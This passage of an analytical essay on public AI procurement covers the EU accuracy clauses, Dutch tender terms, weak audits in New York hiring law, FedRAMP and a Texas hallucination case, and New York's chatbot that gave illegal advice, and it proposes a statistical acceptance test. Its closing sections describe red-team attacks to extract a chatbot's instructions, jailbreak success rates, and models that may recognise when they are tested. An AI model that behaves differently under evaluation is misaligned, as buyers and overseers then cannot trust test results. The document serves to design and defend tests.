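| Help with explaining individual decisions | Included | Optional | Included |
| Audit article | Included | Included | Absent |

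The missing audit article is a serious loss for a city buying a chatbot, because an accuracy figure in Annex G is of little use if the city can't get the supplier's evidence for it. Cooley reports that the official commentary on the clauses suggests including audit mechanisms even when an AI system poses no clear risk. The city could copy article 20 into its light contract. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the privacy association IAPP, similarly treats the two versions as a library of clauses buyers can choose from.

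But a buyer who starts with the light version may not know what it lacks, as Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, warned in 2023. He expected most AI purchases to use that version.

### An empty shell

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls article 8 "an empty shell" because it leaves all the substance to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. He considers the 2025 changes "really minor" and finds the commentary on article 8 just as limited.

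Sanchez-Graells is right about the annexes but understates how much the revision helps buyers. The new rule that thresholds must be set in advance gives a buyer something to enforce even if Annex G is blank, because a supplier that tested without a threshold has broken the contract. But the revision also made some terms worse for buyers, including those on remaining risk and substantial modifications.

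His deeper objection is about who will fill in the annexes. In 2023 he predicted that buyers would refer to technical standards, negotiate the content with suppliers, or ask bidders to propose how to regulate accuracy. In each case, he argued, the buyer becomes a "rule-taker", accepting requirements somebody else wrote. Only a few highly skilled buyers could complete the annexes well, and they would hardly need a template. The others might assume that the clauses had dealt with the problem.

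The usual reply is that the right level of accuracy depends on the use, so no template can set it. *Unclear on AI Contracting in the EU* (2023), from the legal blog Privacy World, explains that the parties are responsible for adapting the clauses to their context. Wall likewise writes that such clauses cannot be "a one-size-fits-all solution".

This is a good reason not to print a number in Annex G, but it doesn't justify leaving the annex almost blank. The annex could have fields for the metric, the test data, the sample size, the person who grades disputed cases, and the largest acceptable gap between groups, with completed examples for a few common products. Sanchez-Graells himself proposes a library of well-developed options for each annex. He thinks this would take significant investment, but the cost would probably be small compared with that of thousands of public bodies each doing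 the work alone.

Letting bidders propose the accuracy level is also less harmful than he suggests, as long as the city controls the test. The city could publish the metric and a minimum level, give extra points to bidders who promise more, and write the winner's promise into Annex G. It would then hold the supplier to that promise using test cases the supplier hasn't seen. If bidders also choose the metric and the test cases, his criticism applies fully.

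He also underrates the template's value to buyers with some skill. An official who knows how many wrongful refusals the city can tolerate may not know how to draft an audit right or a list of technical documents, both of which the clauses provide.

Sanchez-Graells says he is criticising the wider policy of regulating AI through contracts, rather than the clauses themselves. He wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on. Such an authority could build up expertise that no small city can afford. But it would add a step to every purchase, and someone would still have to decide how accurate each kind of system must be.

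### The AI Act, its standards and its dates

Article 8 of the clauses follows article 15 of the AI Act. Both require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without giving figures.

The Act relies on harmonised standards for much of the detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 Sanchez-Graells wrote that the AI standards had yet to emerge, and doubted that the process for writing them would ensure a high level of protection. Under the 2025 clauses, if the standards don't cover a requirement or the supplier doesn't apply them in full, the supplier's quality management system must specify how else it will comply.

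Even with a complete set of standards, buyers may still have to set their own performance thresholds. A standard can specify how to measure an error rate without setting a maximum, because the acceptable rate depends on how the buyer uses the system. A city that writes "complies with the relevant standard" in Annex G might therefore get a well-designed measurement without a threshold for passing.

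A buyer that relies on the Act alone also depends on its timetable. The Irish law firm MHC's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026) noted in January that it was still uncertain whether the duties for high-risk AI would start in August 2026, and the EU amended the Act later in the year. The clauses apply from the date in the contract, so a city can hold a supplier to them even if the legal deadline changes. According to the commentary, quoted by Wall, they were "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable".

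### How two Dutch buyers adapted the terms

The Netherlands has gone furthest in turning such terms into documents that buyers can use. In 2024, PIANOo, the government's procurement advice centre, published a module for high-risk AI to accompany the government's standard IT contract (*Module bij de Modelovereenkomst ARBIT-2022 voor de levering van een AI-systeem*). Two tender documents show what individual buyers have done.

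ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, adapted the EU clauses for its tender annex *Aanvullende bepalingen voor de oplevering van een algoritmische toepassing*. Its version of Annex G requires a minimum score "at all times" on four measures and gives the formula for each. In these formulas, a true positive is a case that the system correctly flags, a false positive is one it wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it wrongly passes over:

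- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right.
- Precision is true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Sensitivity is true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- F1 combines the last two: true positives ÷ (true positives + half of all false positives and false negatives).

A buyer needs more measures than accuracy. Suppose a system checks 1,000 invoices, 20 of them fraudulent, and flags 45, of which 15 are fraudulent. Its accuracy is 96.5%, its precision 33%, its sensitivity 75% and its F1 score 46%. A system that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98% and a sensitivity of zero. A contract that required only 97% accuracy would accept that system and reject the one that caught most of the fraudulent invoices.

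The published annex defines the measures but leaves all four minimum scores blank, presumably for staff to fill in for each purchase. It also proposes a check at least every three months and after every substantial modification.

ProRail strengthened other parts of the clauses too. The supplier's judgement about remaining risk must again be reasonable. The supplier must explain which data, other than the training data, it used for testing, and how uncertain it is that the system will do as well on real cases. It has 48 hours to report incidents that its human reviewers notice, and a significant fall in accuracy counts as an incident. But ProRail made the conformity assessment optional and kept the flawed phrase "this article" in the audit terms.

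The four formulas suit systems that sort cases into two groups. They don't fit a chatbot well, because an answer can be partly right, or right but misleading. ProRail's terms also cover AI agents built on LLMs. These agents must be able to describe the inputs to their intermediate steps and may have only the access rights their task requires. A buyer of an agent would still need to define what counts as a correct result before applying the accuracy formula.

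Kadaster, the Dutch land registry, took a different approach in its conditions for AI, *Voorwaarden Artificial Intelligence (AI) en Algoritmische toepassingen (AT)*, which contain no accuracy figure and no space for one. The conditions let the registry commission independent audits of how the system works and require the supplier to demonstrate the system with test data, including unusual cases. The supplier must report relevant changes to the AI within five days. If the registry then considers the use of AI undesirable, it can end the contract with 30 days' notice, without having to prove that the system has become less accurate.

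## Audits and certificates that did not show how a system behaves

The EU clauses let a supplier assess its own system. A buyer that wants more can ask for an outside audit or an official certificate, but these may be checkbox assurance, which shows that a document or procedure exists but not how the system behaves. Three American cases show how this happens.

Of these examples, only FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, involves government purchasing, and it concerns cloud security rather than AI. New York City's law on hiring software regulates employers, and the Texas case against Pieces Technologies was about advertising to hospitals. Both are still relevant to tenders because employers and hospitals, like public buyers, mostly buy software they can't inspect and have to rely on someone else's figures.

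### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers private employers and city agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. Every year they must have an independent auditor measure how the tool treats people of each sex and race. They must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

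The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that ratio, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

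For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, so even this low share may overstate compliance with the law.

The study can't show that most of the other employers broke the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program and both give its score 40% of the weight. The employer that gives two interviews 30% each needs an audit, while the one that gives a single interview 60% doesn't. A job seeker who finds no audit on either website can't tell which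 employer is exempt.

The employer might also use no such tool, or have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers could therefore count the employers that had complied, but couldn't tell how many were required to. A buyer would have the same problem with a tender that asked for an audit "where the supplier considers the system high-risk".

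### Approving a cloud that reviewers couldn't assess

FedRAMP, part of the US General Services Administration, reviews cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to do its own review. In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica used internal records and interviews to report how FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft suite for sensitive government data.

FedRAMP began the review in April 2020. It wanted diagrams from Microsoft showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers, and suggested starting with email alone. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of work.

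A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services. It found fundamental issues, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. Agencies could use the product during the review, and the Justice Department had done so since 2020, so a refusal would have disrupted several agencies. The approval came with conditions and a cover report that listed deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. An official who checked only the approved list would have missed these warnings.

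Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and has met the conditions. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, said something was always missing from the diagrams "because there was no standard" for drawing them. That complaint is reasonable for the start of the process, but the reviewers later gave Microsoft a template. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

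GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The approval looks doubtful even by that standard, because the reviewers mainly complained that they lacked information. The approval is poor evidence that GCC High is secure, though it may well be.

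### One severe error in 100,000

The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells hospitals generative AI software that summarises patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same number.

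Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled (Office of the Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*).

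According to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, for five years Pieces must either disclose what such a metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor. The settlement does not establish whether the original figure was right, but it calls for the information a hospital would have needed to judge that figure, starting with a definition of the metric.

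HIPAA Journal reports that Pieces used "hallucination" for outputs that were incorrect or misleading. The term usually covers only false content that a model states confidently. A summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy is dangerously misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. The hospital also needs to know whether the hallucination rate is per statement, per summary or per some other unit. If 1 in 100,000 statements contains a severe error and each summary has 20 statements, 1 in 5,000 summaries could contain a severe error.

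The sample matters because such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. If testers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years. A supplier that had checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors could claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000.

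The result also depends on who does the grading. If hurried doctors miss half the severe errors, the measured rate will be half the true rate. An AI model used as a grader may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. Testers can plant known errors and report how many the graders catch.

With this information, a hospital could check the claim much more easily than the supplier could prove it. Suppose the hospital grades 3,000 of its own summaries and finds two severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding two or more would be less than 1 in 2,000. The hospital would have good grounds to reject the figure, at least for its own patients.

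### A document in place of a measurement

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 New York bias audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but 16% used test data, and some of those audits used randomly generated applicant scores. Random scores can't show how a tool treats applicants, but an employer could still post the results as a bias audit.

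Audits of real hiring also had missing data. In 83% of all the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also assessed 50 women who didn't state their sex. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's actual selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

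Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

An audit may also describe other employers' use of the tool. The rules let employers pool their data, and a reader often can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share some underlying results. But employers set different cut-off scores, so one may reject many more people from a particular group than another does with the same software. The model cards that US agencies must request from developers have a similar limit, because they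 describe a model before an agency has configured it.

### Letting the audited company choose

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could therefore get a good result by commissioning an audit of software that ranks people fairly, even if managers then ignore the women on the shortlist.

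Employers also have some practical control over which results the public sees. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The law gives employers a reason to keep their audits to themselves. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published audit could cost far more. Results were worse in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Even so, the published audits may show better results than the ones employers withheld.

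FedRAMP's outside assessors are paid by the companies they assess. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos still recommended Microsoft's GCC High. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

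GSA's defence is hard to reconcile with FedRAMP's own practice. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. Assessors wouldn't have needed this private channel if they had felt free to criticise their clients.

The UK plans to certify assessors, which should make them more competent, but a competent assessor may still be lenient so that the supplier hires it again. A public buyer could choose the assessor itself and recover the cost from the supplier through a fixed fee. The supplier could then no longer reward a lenient assessor with more work.

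### Testing a version nobody uses

When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the results meant that the software had changed, because the audits gave no version number. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audits, so an employer could have a new audit, as the law requires, without any new evidence. Some employers and auditors had also replaced the earlier audit with the new one at the same web address.

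Even an audit with fresh data can go out of date before the year ends if the supplier replaces the underlying model. Pieces' claimed rate would have had the same problem, since a rate measured on one model doesn't apply to its successor. A contract can require every report to name the version and the dates of the test data, and can treat the report as expired once the supplier changes the model.

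### Findings without consequences

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law, mainly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

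The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached the department. Rejected candidates may not call at all, because they may not know that software scored them. In an article by SHRM, the human resources association, the journalist Hilke Schellmann called the law "absolutely toothless" because of the discretion it gives employers.

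The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. This should reveal more than reading their reports. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has added staff and a research division and taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. But better enforcement of this law would mainly produce more audits, and an employer that published a very poor impact ratio would still have met its duty to publish.

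FedRAMP had the power to refuse approval, but by the time the second team reported, so many agencies relied on GCC High that refusal seemed worse than approval. A buyer can avoid this by limiting a product to a small trial until the review is over. For an AI system, the trial would also provide realistic test cases.

### Purchases that bypass the tender

Johnson and colleagues found that city staff can buy systems with a purchasing card or by joining another government's contract. Better audit requirements in tenders won't help in either case. A buyer using a card may never speak to the vendor, let alone ask for an audit. A city that joins an existing contract may inherit an audit, but the results will come from the other government's data and settings, much like the pooled results in New York.

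Johnson and colleagues interviewed too few people to show how common such purchases are. City governments may not know either. A second state audit found that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. But an agency can't report a tool it doesn't know about, and an employee may have bought a monthly subscription without registering it.

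The finance department is better placed to find these purchases because it records every card payment. It could require staff to register any AI subscription before the city reimburses or renews it. A full audit would be excessive for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, but if an employee starts using it to answer questions about benefits, the city should test it as it would a product bought by tender.

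### Whether documents deter false claims

Supporters of documentation duties can reply that false written claims expose suppliers to punishment. Texas consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces, the firm in that settlement, paid nothing but had to accept five years of conditions on its claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) concluded that Texas had signalled stricter standards for how companies measure and advertise the output of generative AI.

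In 2021 the Justice Department began using the False Claims Act against federal contractors that knowingly misrepresent their cybersecurity. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of misleading agencies about whether a cloud platform met FedRAMP's standards, hiding deficiencies from outside assessors, and telling colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors haven't charged, says it reported the matter itself.

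A serious argument for paperwork is that it gives investigators something specific to check. Prosecutors could compare the alleged statements with FedRAMP's written standards, and in New York the Comptroller's staff could find faults in the audits because they were published.

But liability deters only claims that somebody could prove false. A supplier that promises "processes designed to promote accuracy" risks very little, and one that accurately discloses a very high error rate has made no false claim. The False Claims Act also requires prosecutors to show that the supplier knew its claim was false or was reckless about it, and a supplier that never tests its product may not know whether its claims are true.

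The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage disclosure, and may be why some New York employers paid for audits but kept them private. A public buyer has more leverage than a job seeker because it can withhold payment until it receives the results. It could offer to keep the results confidential, which would make suppliers more candid but prevent outside researchers from finding flaws like those Gerchick and colleagues found.

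A more precise document gives both sides of this argument more of what they want. Suppose a supplier signs a statement that version 4.2 made 12 severe errors in 40,000 randomly chosen summaries, with an attached definition of a severe error and two doctors grading each summary. A hospital can use that figure to decide whether to buy. If the supplier invented it, a prosecutor could start with the grading records or their absence.

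## New York City's business chatbot, and a clause that could have been tested

New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners in September 2023 and had taken it down by 4 February 2026. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised the chatbot would give "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. Journalists and auditors found that it often gave wrong answers or none, but the auditors and the city disagreed about how often this happened because they counted differently.

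### Advice to break the law

The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024 with questions a small business might ask. It replied that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three practices were illegal, with rare exceptions for landlords, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

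*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the tool online after the story. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and the city added a warning that the chatbot was a "beta product" and that users should not treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

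An adviser to the mayor compared the chatbot with the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved over time. That defence is reasonable when users know they are using a trial, but the city had promoted the chatbot as trustworthy. An employer who kept workers' tips in 2024 would have broken the law however much the chatbot later improved.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the reported cost of building its foundations alone at nearly $600,000, but The Markup couldn't establish what it cost to maintain. When the city took the chatbot down, it wrote on the web page that the "beta test has ended".

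### Two accuracy rates for one chatbot

The city's technology office, which ran the chatbot, said that over 95% of its responses were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this. The office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" instead of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked, the auditors got weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office also left out responses it had labelled as having "room for improvement".

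The two sides disagreed about complaints in the same way. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated the answers 70 times, 50 of them negatively. The office preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all responses, about 2%, while the auditors counted them as a share of ratings, 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and an employer wrongly told that she can keep her workers' tips may be satisfied with the answer.

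The auditors also asked the same question about restaurant rubbish twice. The chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. It did not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but did when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The office replied, correctly, that generative AI may not always be consistent. But residents type questions both ways, so a test has to include both.

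### What the contract required

The AI Now Institute (2024) told the City Council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft "exists outside of the public record". Outsiders can't tell whether it set an accuracy level or an acceptance test for the chatbot. Public notices of other MyCity contracts can be very short. The City Record's *7-858-0625A MYCITY SR SERVICE DESIGNER* (2026) describes the services in a contract worth up to $379,600 with little more than a job title.

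There is also little evidence of testing. The technology office gave the New York City Comptroller a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

By contrast, the city had a written standard for speed. Pages had to respond in under three seconds on average, and 90% of responses had to take less than five. The office's own tests showed that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load, so the auditors could point to a failure. The office replied that loading it was a "complex" transaction, for which the limits were 30 and 50 seconds. Even a numerical threshold can be disputed if the buyer hasn't defined what it applies to.

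MyCity as a whole had about 50 vendors. The city paid one of them $2.5 million for planning work, but could not show the auditors that it had received the detailed plans listed in the contracts. The office says it never intended the vendor to provide some of those plans. With so many companies involved, a clause on accuracy would have needed to make one company responsible for the finished chatbot.

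### The missing clause

The city could have used a clause like this one:

1. The clause covers every answer the chatbot gives the public about running a business in the city. The supplier is responsible for the whole answer, whoever made the underlying model.
2. The city draws 775 questions at random from those that users asked in the past three months. It removes personal details and questions on other subjects, but keeps the original spelling and grammar. The supplier does not see the questions before the test.
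3. An answer is materially wrong if a business owner who followed it would probably break a law, lose money or a legal right, or miss a deadline. Omitting an exception that matters to the question counts. Graders apply the law as it stands on the day of the test.
4. Two people who know the city's rules grade each answer separately, without knowing which supplier or version produced it. If they disagree, a third grader decides.
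5. The chatbot passes if at most 3 of the 775 answers are materially wrong and it leaves at most 63 questions unanswered.
6. It must also correctly answer 40 set questions on subjects such as wages, tips and housing vouchers, each in five different wordings.
7. The supplier records the exact version of the model, system prompt, filters and reference documents. The city tests that combination through the public website.
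8. The city repeats the full test twice a year and before any change to the model, system prompt or filters goes live. After a change to the reference documents, it repeats the 40 set questions.
9. If the chatbot fails, the city can take it offline and stop paying. The supplier has 30 days to fix it and gets one retest with new questions. After a second failure, the city can end the contract and recover the cost of both tests. Errors copied from the city's own pages do not reduce the supplier's payment.

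The city could have built such a test from questions people had already asked the chatbot. Its technology commissioner told the Council that the city collected these questions and the business areas they concerned (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). A new chatbot has no user questions yet, so the first test could use questions people asked the city's 311 helpline. A European city could put most of this clause in the accuracy annex, which the EU's template leaves almost blank.

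The limit on unanswered questions matters because a chatbot that declines every hard question makes few errors. In one of its own reviews, the technology office found that the chatbot had not answered 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered. As with face-matching software, the buyer has to limit both kinds of failure in the same test. If the chatbot leaves no more than 63 test questions unanswered, the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence that it leaves fewer than 10% of questions unanswered.

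### How many questions to ask

A chatbot that is materially wrong 1% of the time answers any one randomly chosen question acceptably with probability 0.99. It gets through *n* such questions without an error with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a clean test to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that probability has to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The city therefore needs the chatbot to answer 299 questions with no errors. To allow up to three errors, the city has to add the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors at a true error rate of 1%. With 775 questions, these are about 0.04%, 0.3%, 1.3% and 3.3%, or just under 5% in total.

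Both tests are equally hard on a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1%, but the longer one is much fairer to a good chatbot:

| True rate of materially wrong answers | Chance of passing with 0 errors in 299 | Chance of passing with up to 3 errors in 775 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A supplier that wants to be confident of passing needs an error rate of about 1 in 500, not 1 in 100, and will price its bid accordingly. The clause favors the city when the test is inconclusive. If the city had to prove that the rate was above 1%, it would need at least 14 wrong answers out of 775. Between 4 and 13 wrong answers don't establish whether the rate is above or below 1%, so the contract has to specify which party such a result counts against. For advice about the law, it seems right that it should count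 against the supplier.

The limit on retests matters for a similar reason. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

A much lower threshold would be impractical. At the rate people used the chatbot in the summer of 2025, it would take more than 22 years to collect the roughly 300,000 questions needed to support the rate of 1 in 100,000 that Pieces advertised to hospitals.

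### Mistakes by graders

Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and a grader catches every wrong answer but also wrongly fails 2% of good ones. The measured rate is then:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0298, or about 3%

In a test of 775 questions, this grader would mark about 15 correct answers as wrong, so even a perfect chatbot would almost certainly fail the test. When real errors are rare, a grader that is slightly too strict can wrongly fail more answers than there are real errors.

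The clause largely solves this problem by adding a third grader. Suppose each grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers and misses 10% of wrong ones. If the graders' mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will fail only about 0.12% of correct answers and will catch about 97% of wrong ones. If 1% of the answers were actually wrong, the measured rate would be about 1.1%.

But a majority vote won't help if all three graders make the same mistake, such as misreading a rule on tips. They should agree on an answer key before they see the chatbot's replies, and the supplier should be able to challenge the key by citing the law. The whole test has 975 answers, including 200 to the set questions in their different wordings. At three minutes per answer, two graders would need about 98 hours between them, plus some time for the third grader. Paying for this would be a modest cost next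 to the nearly $600,000 the city reportedly spent on the chatbot's foundations.

### Detecting a change

After an update, the city may want to know whether the chatbot has become worse. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of questions for each version:

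*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.01 × 0.99) + (0.02 × 0.98)] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,313

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference the city wants to detect. The result is about 2,300 questions per version, or roughly two months of the chatbot's traffic. With 400 questions per version, the city would detect the doubling at best about one time in five.

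The city can use fewer questions if it asks both versions the same ones and counts only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. It needs the fewest, about 800, when the new version repeats all the old version's errors and adds new ones.

Requiring each version to pass the original test would take even less work. A version with a 2% error rate would almost never get through 775 questions with three errors or fewer, so the city could reject it without proving that it was worse than the last one. A fixed pass mark has this practical advantage over the side-by-side comparison that the US General Services Administration's clause allows.

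### Checking which model is answering

A test result is useful only if the chatbot that passed is the one residents use. In 2024 The Markup asked the New York chatbot a question that a tenants' lawyer had already asked it, about withholding rent when a landlord won't make repairs. The Markup got two answers, both very different from the one the lawyer had received. The journalists suspected that the city was changing the chatbot, but from outside they couldn't distinguish a change from random variation in the answers.

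A buyer that holds the model's files can check their digital fingerprint, as the Pentagon can with Claude. The buyer also needs fingerprints of the system prompt, filters and reference documents, because changing any of them can change the answers. With a hosted model, the buyer normally sees only a version name supplied by the company. The contract can require the supplier to log the version with every answer and to let an auditor compare the logs with its deployment records. Some server chips can also sign a record of the software they have loaded, but the supplier has to set this up.

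A buyer can use a fixed set of prompts to check whether the live service still matches the version it tested. Suppose it asks the tested version 200 times to pick a number from 1 to 10, and the answer is 7 140 times. A month later, the live service answers 7 only 90 times out of 200. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance, so something has changed, though it could be a setting rather than the model. Matching results are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since two versions may behave alike on the chosen prompts.

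The buyer should use many such prompts, of different lengths and difficulty, because a supplier might send only easy questions to a cheaper model. The buyer should also send them from ordinary accounts at irregular times. Otherwise, the supplier could recognise the checks and use the approved model to answer them.

### Rare questions and hostile users

The 775 questions are used to estimate the error rate on the kinds of questions people have already asked. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general government services, so a sample of earlier business questions would not have measured how well it handled the new subjects. A random sample also contains few examples of any rare question. If 1 question in 500 concerns housing vouchers, a chatbot that gets all of them wrong would make only one or two extra errors in the test and could still pass. The 40 set questions are meant to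 catch this kind of failure.

The sample also contains few hostile users, such as someone trying to make the chatbot insult the mayor or reveal its instructions. Red-teaming is the natural way to find weaknesses that such users could exploit, and the New York City Comptroller also recommended it for finding inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The technology office replied that it already did red-teaming and that the chatbot was 95–99% accurate. But the accuracy rate doesn't address the recommendation, because a chatbot can be right 99% of the time with ordinary users and still fail whenever somebody uses a particular trick.

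The journalists in New York, much like a red team, chose questions where a wrong answer would matter. They showed that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but nobody could calculate from their results how often business owners received it.

Even in a very large red-teaming exercise, the success rate depends heavily on who takes part. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a competition held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them, but only 1,179 participants succeeded at all. The rate is still useful for comparing models that face the same attackers. In this competition, it ranged from 0.3% per attempt for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

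A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because attackers can keep trying. At 0.3% per attempt, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A contract could require the supplier to fix, within a set time, every serious weakness that a red team finds, and separately limit the success rate of an agreed set of attacks.

### When a model recognises the test

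If a model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its test results could be unrepresentative. Törnberg and Schimmel's work on political questionnaires provides some evidence that models respond to who appears to be testing them. But the asker in that work stated an identity, so it doesn't show how often models detect a test without being told.

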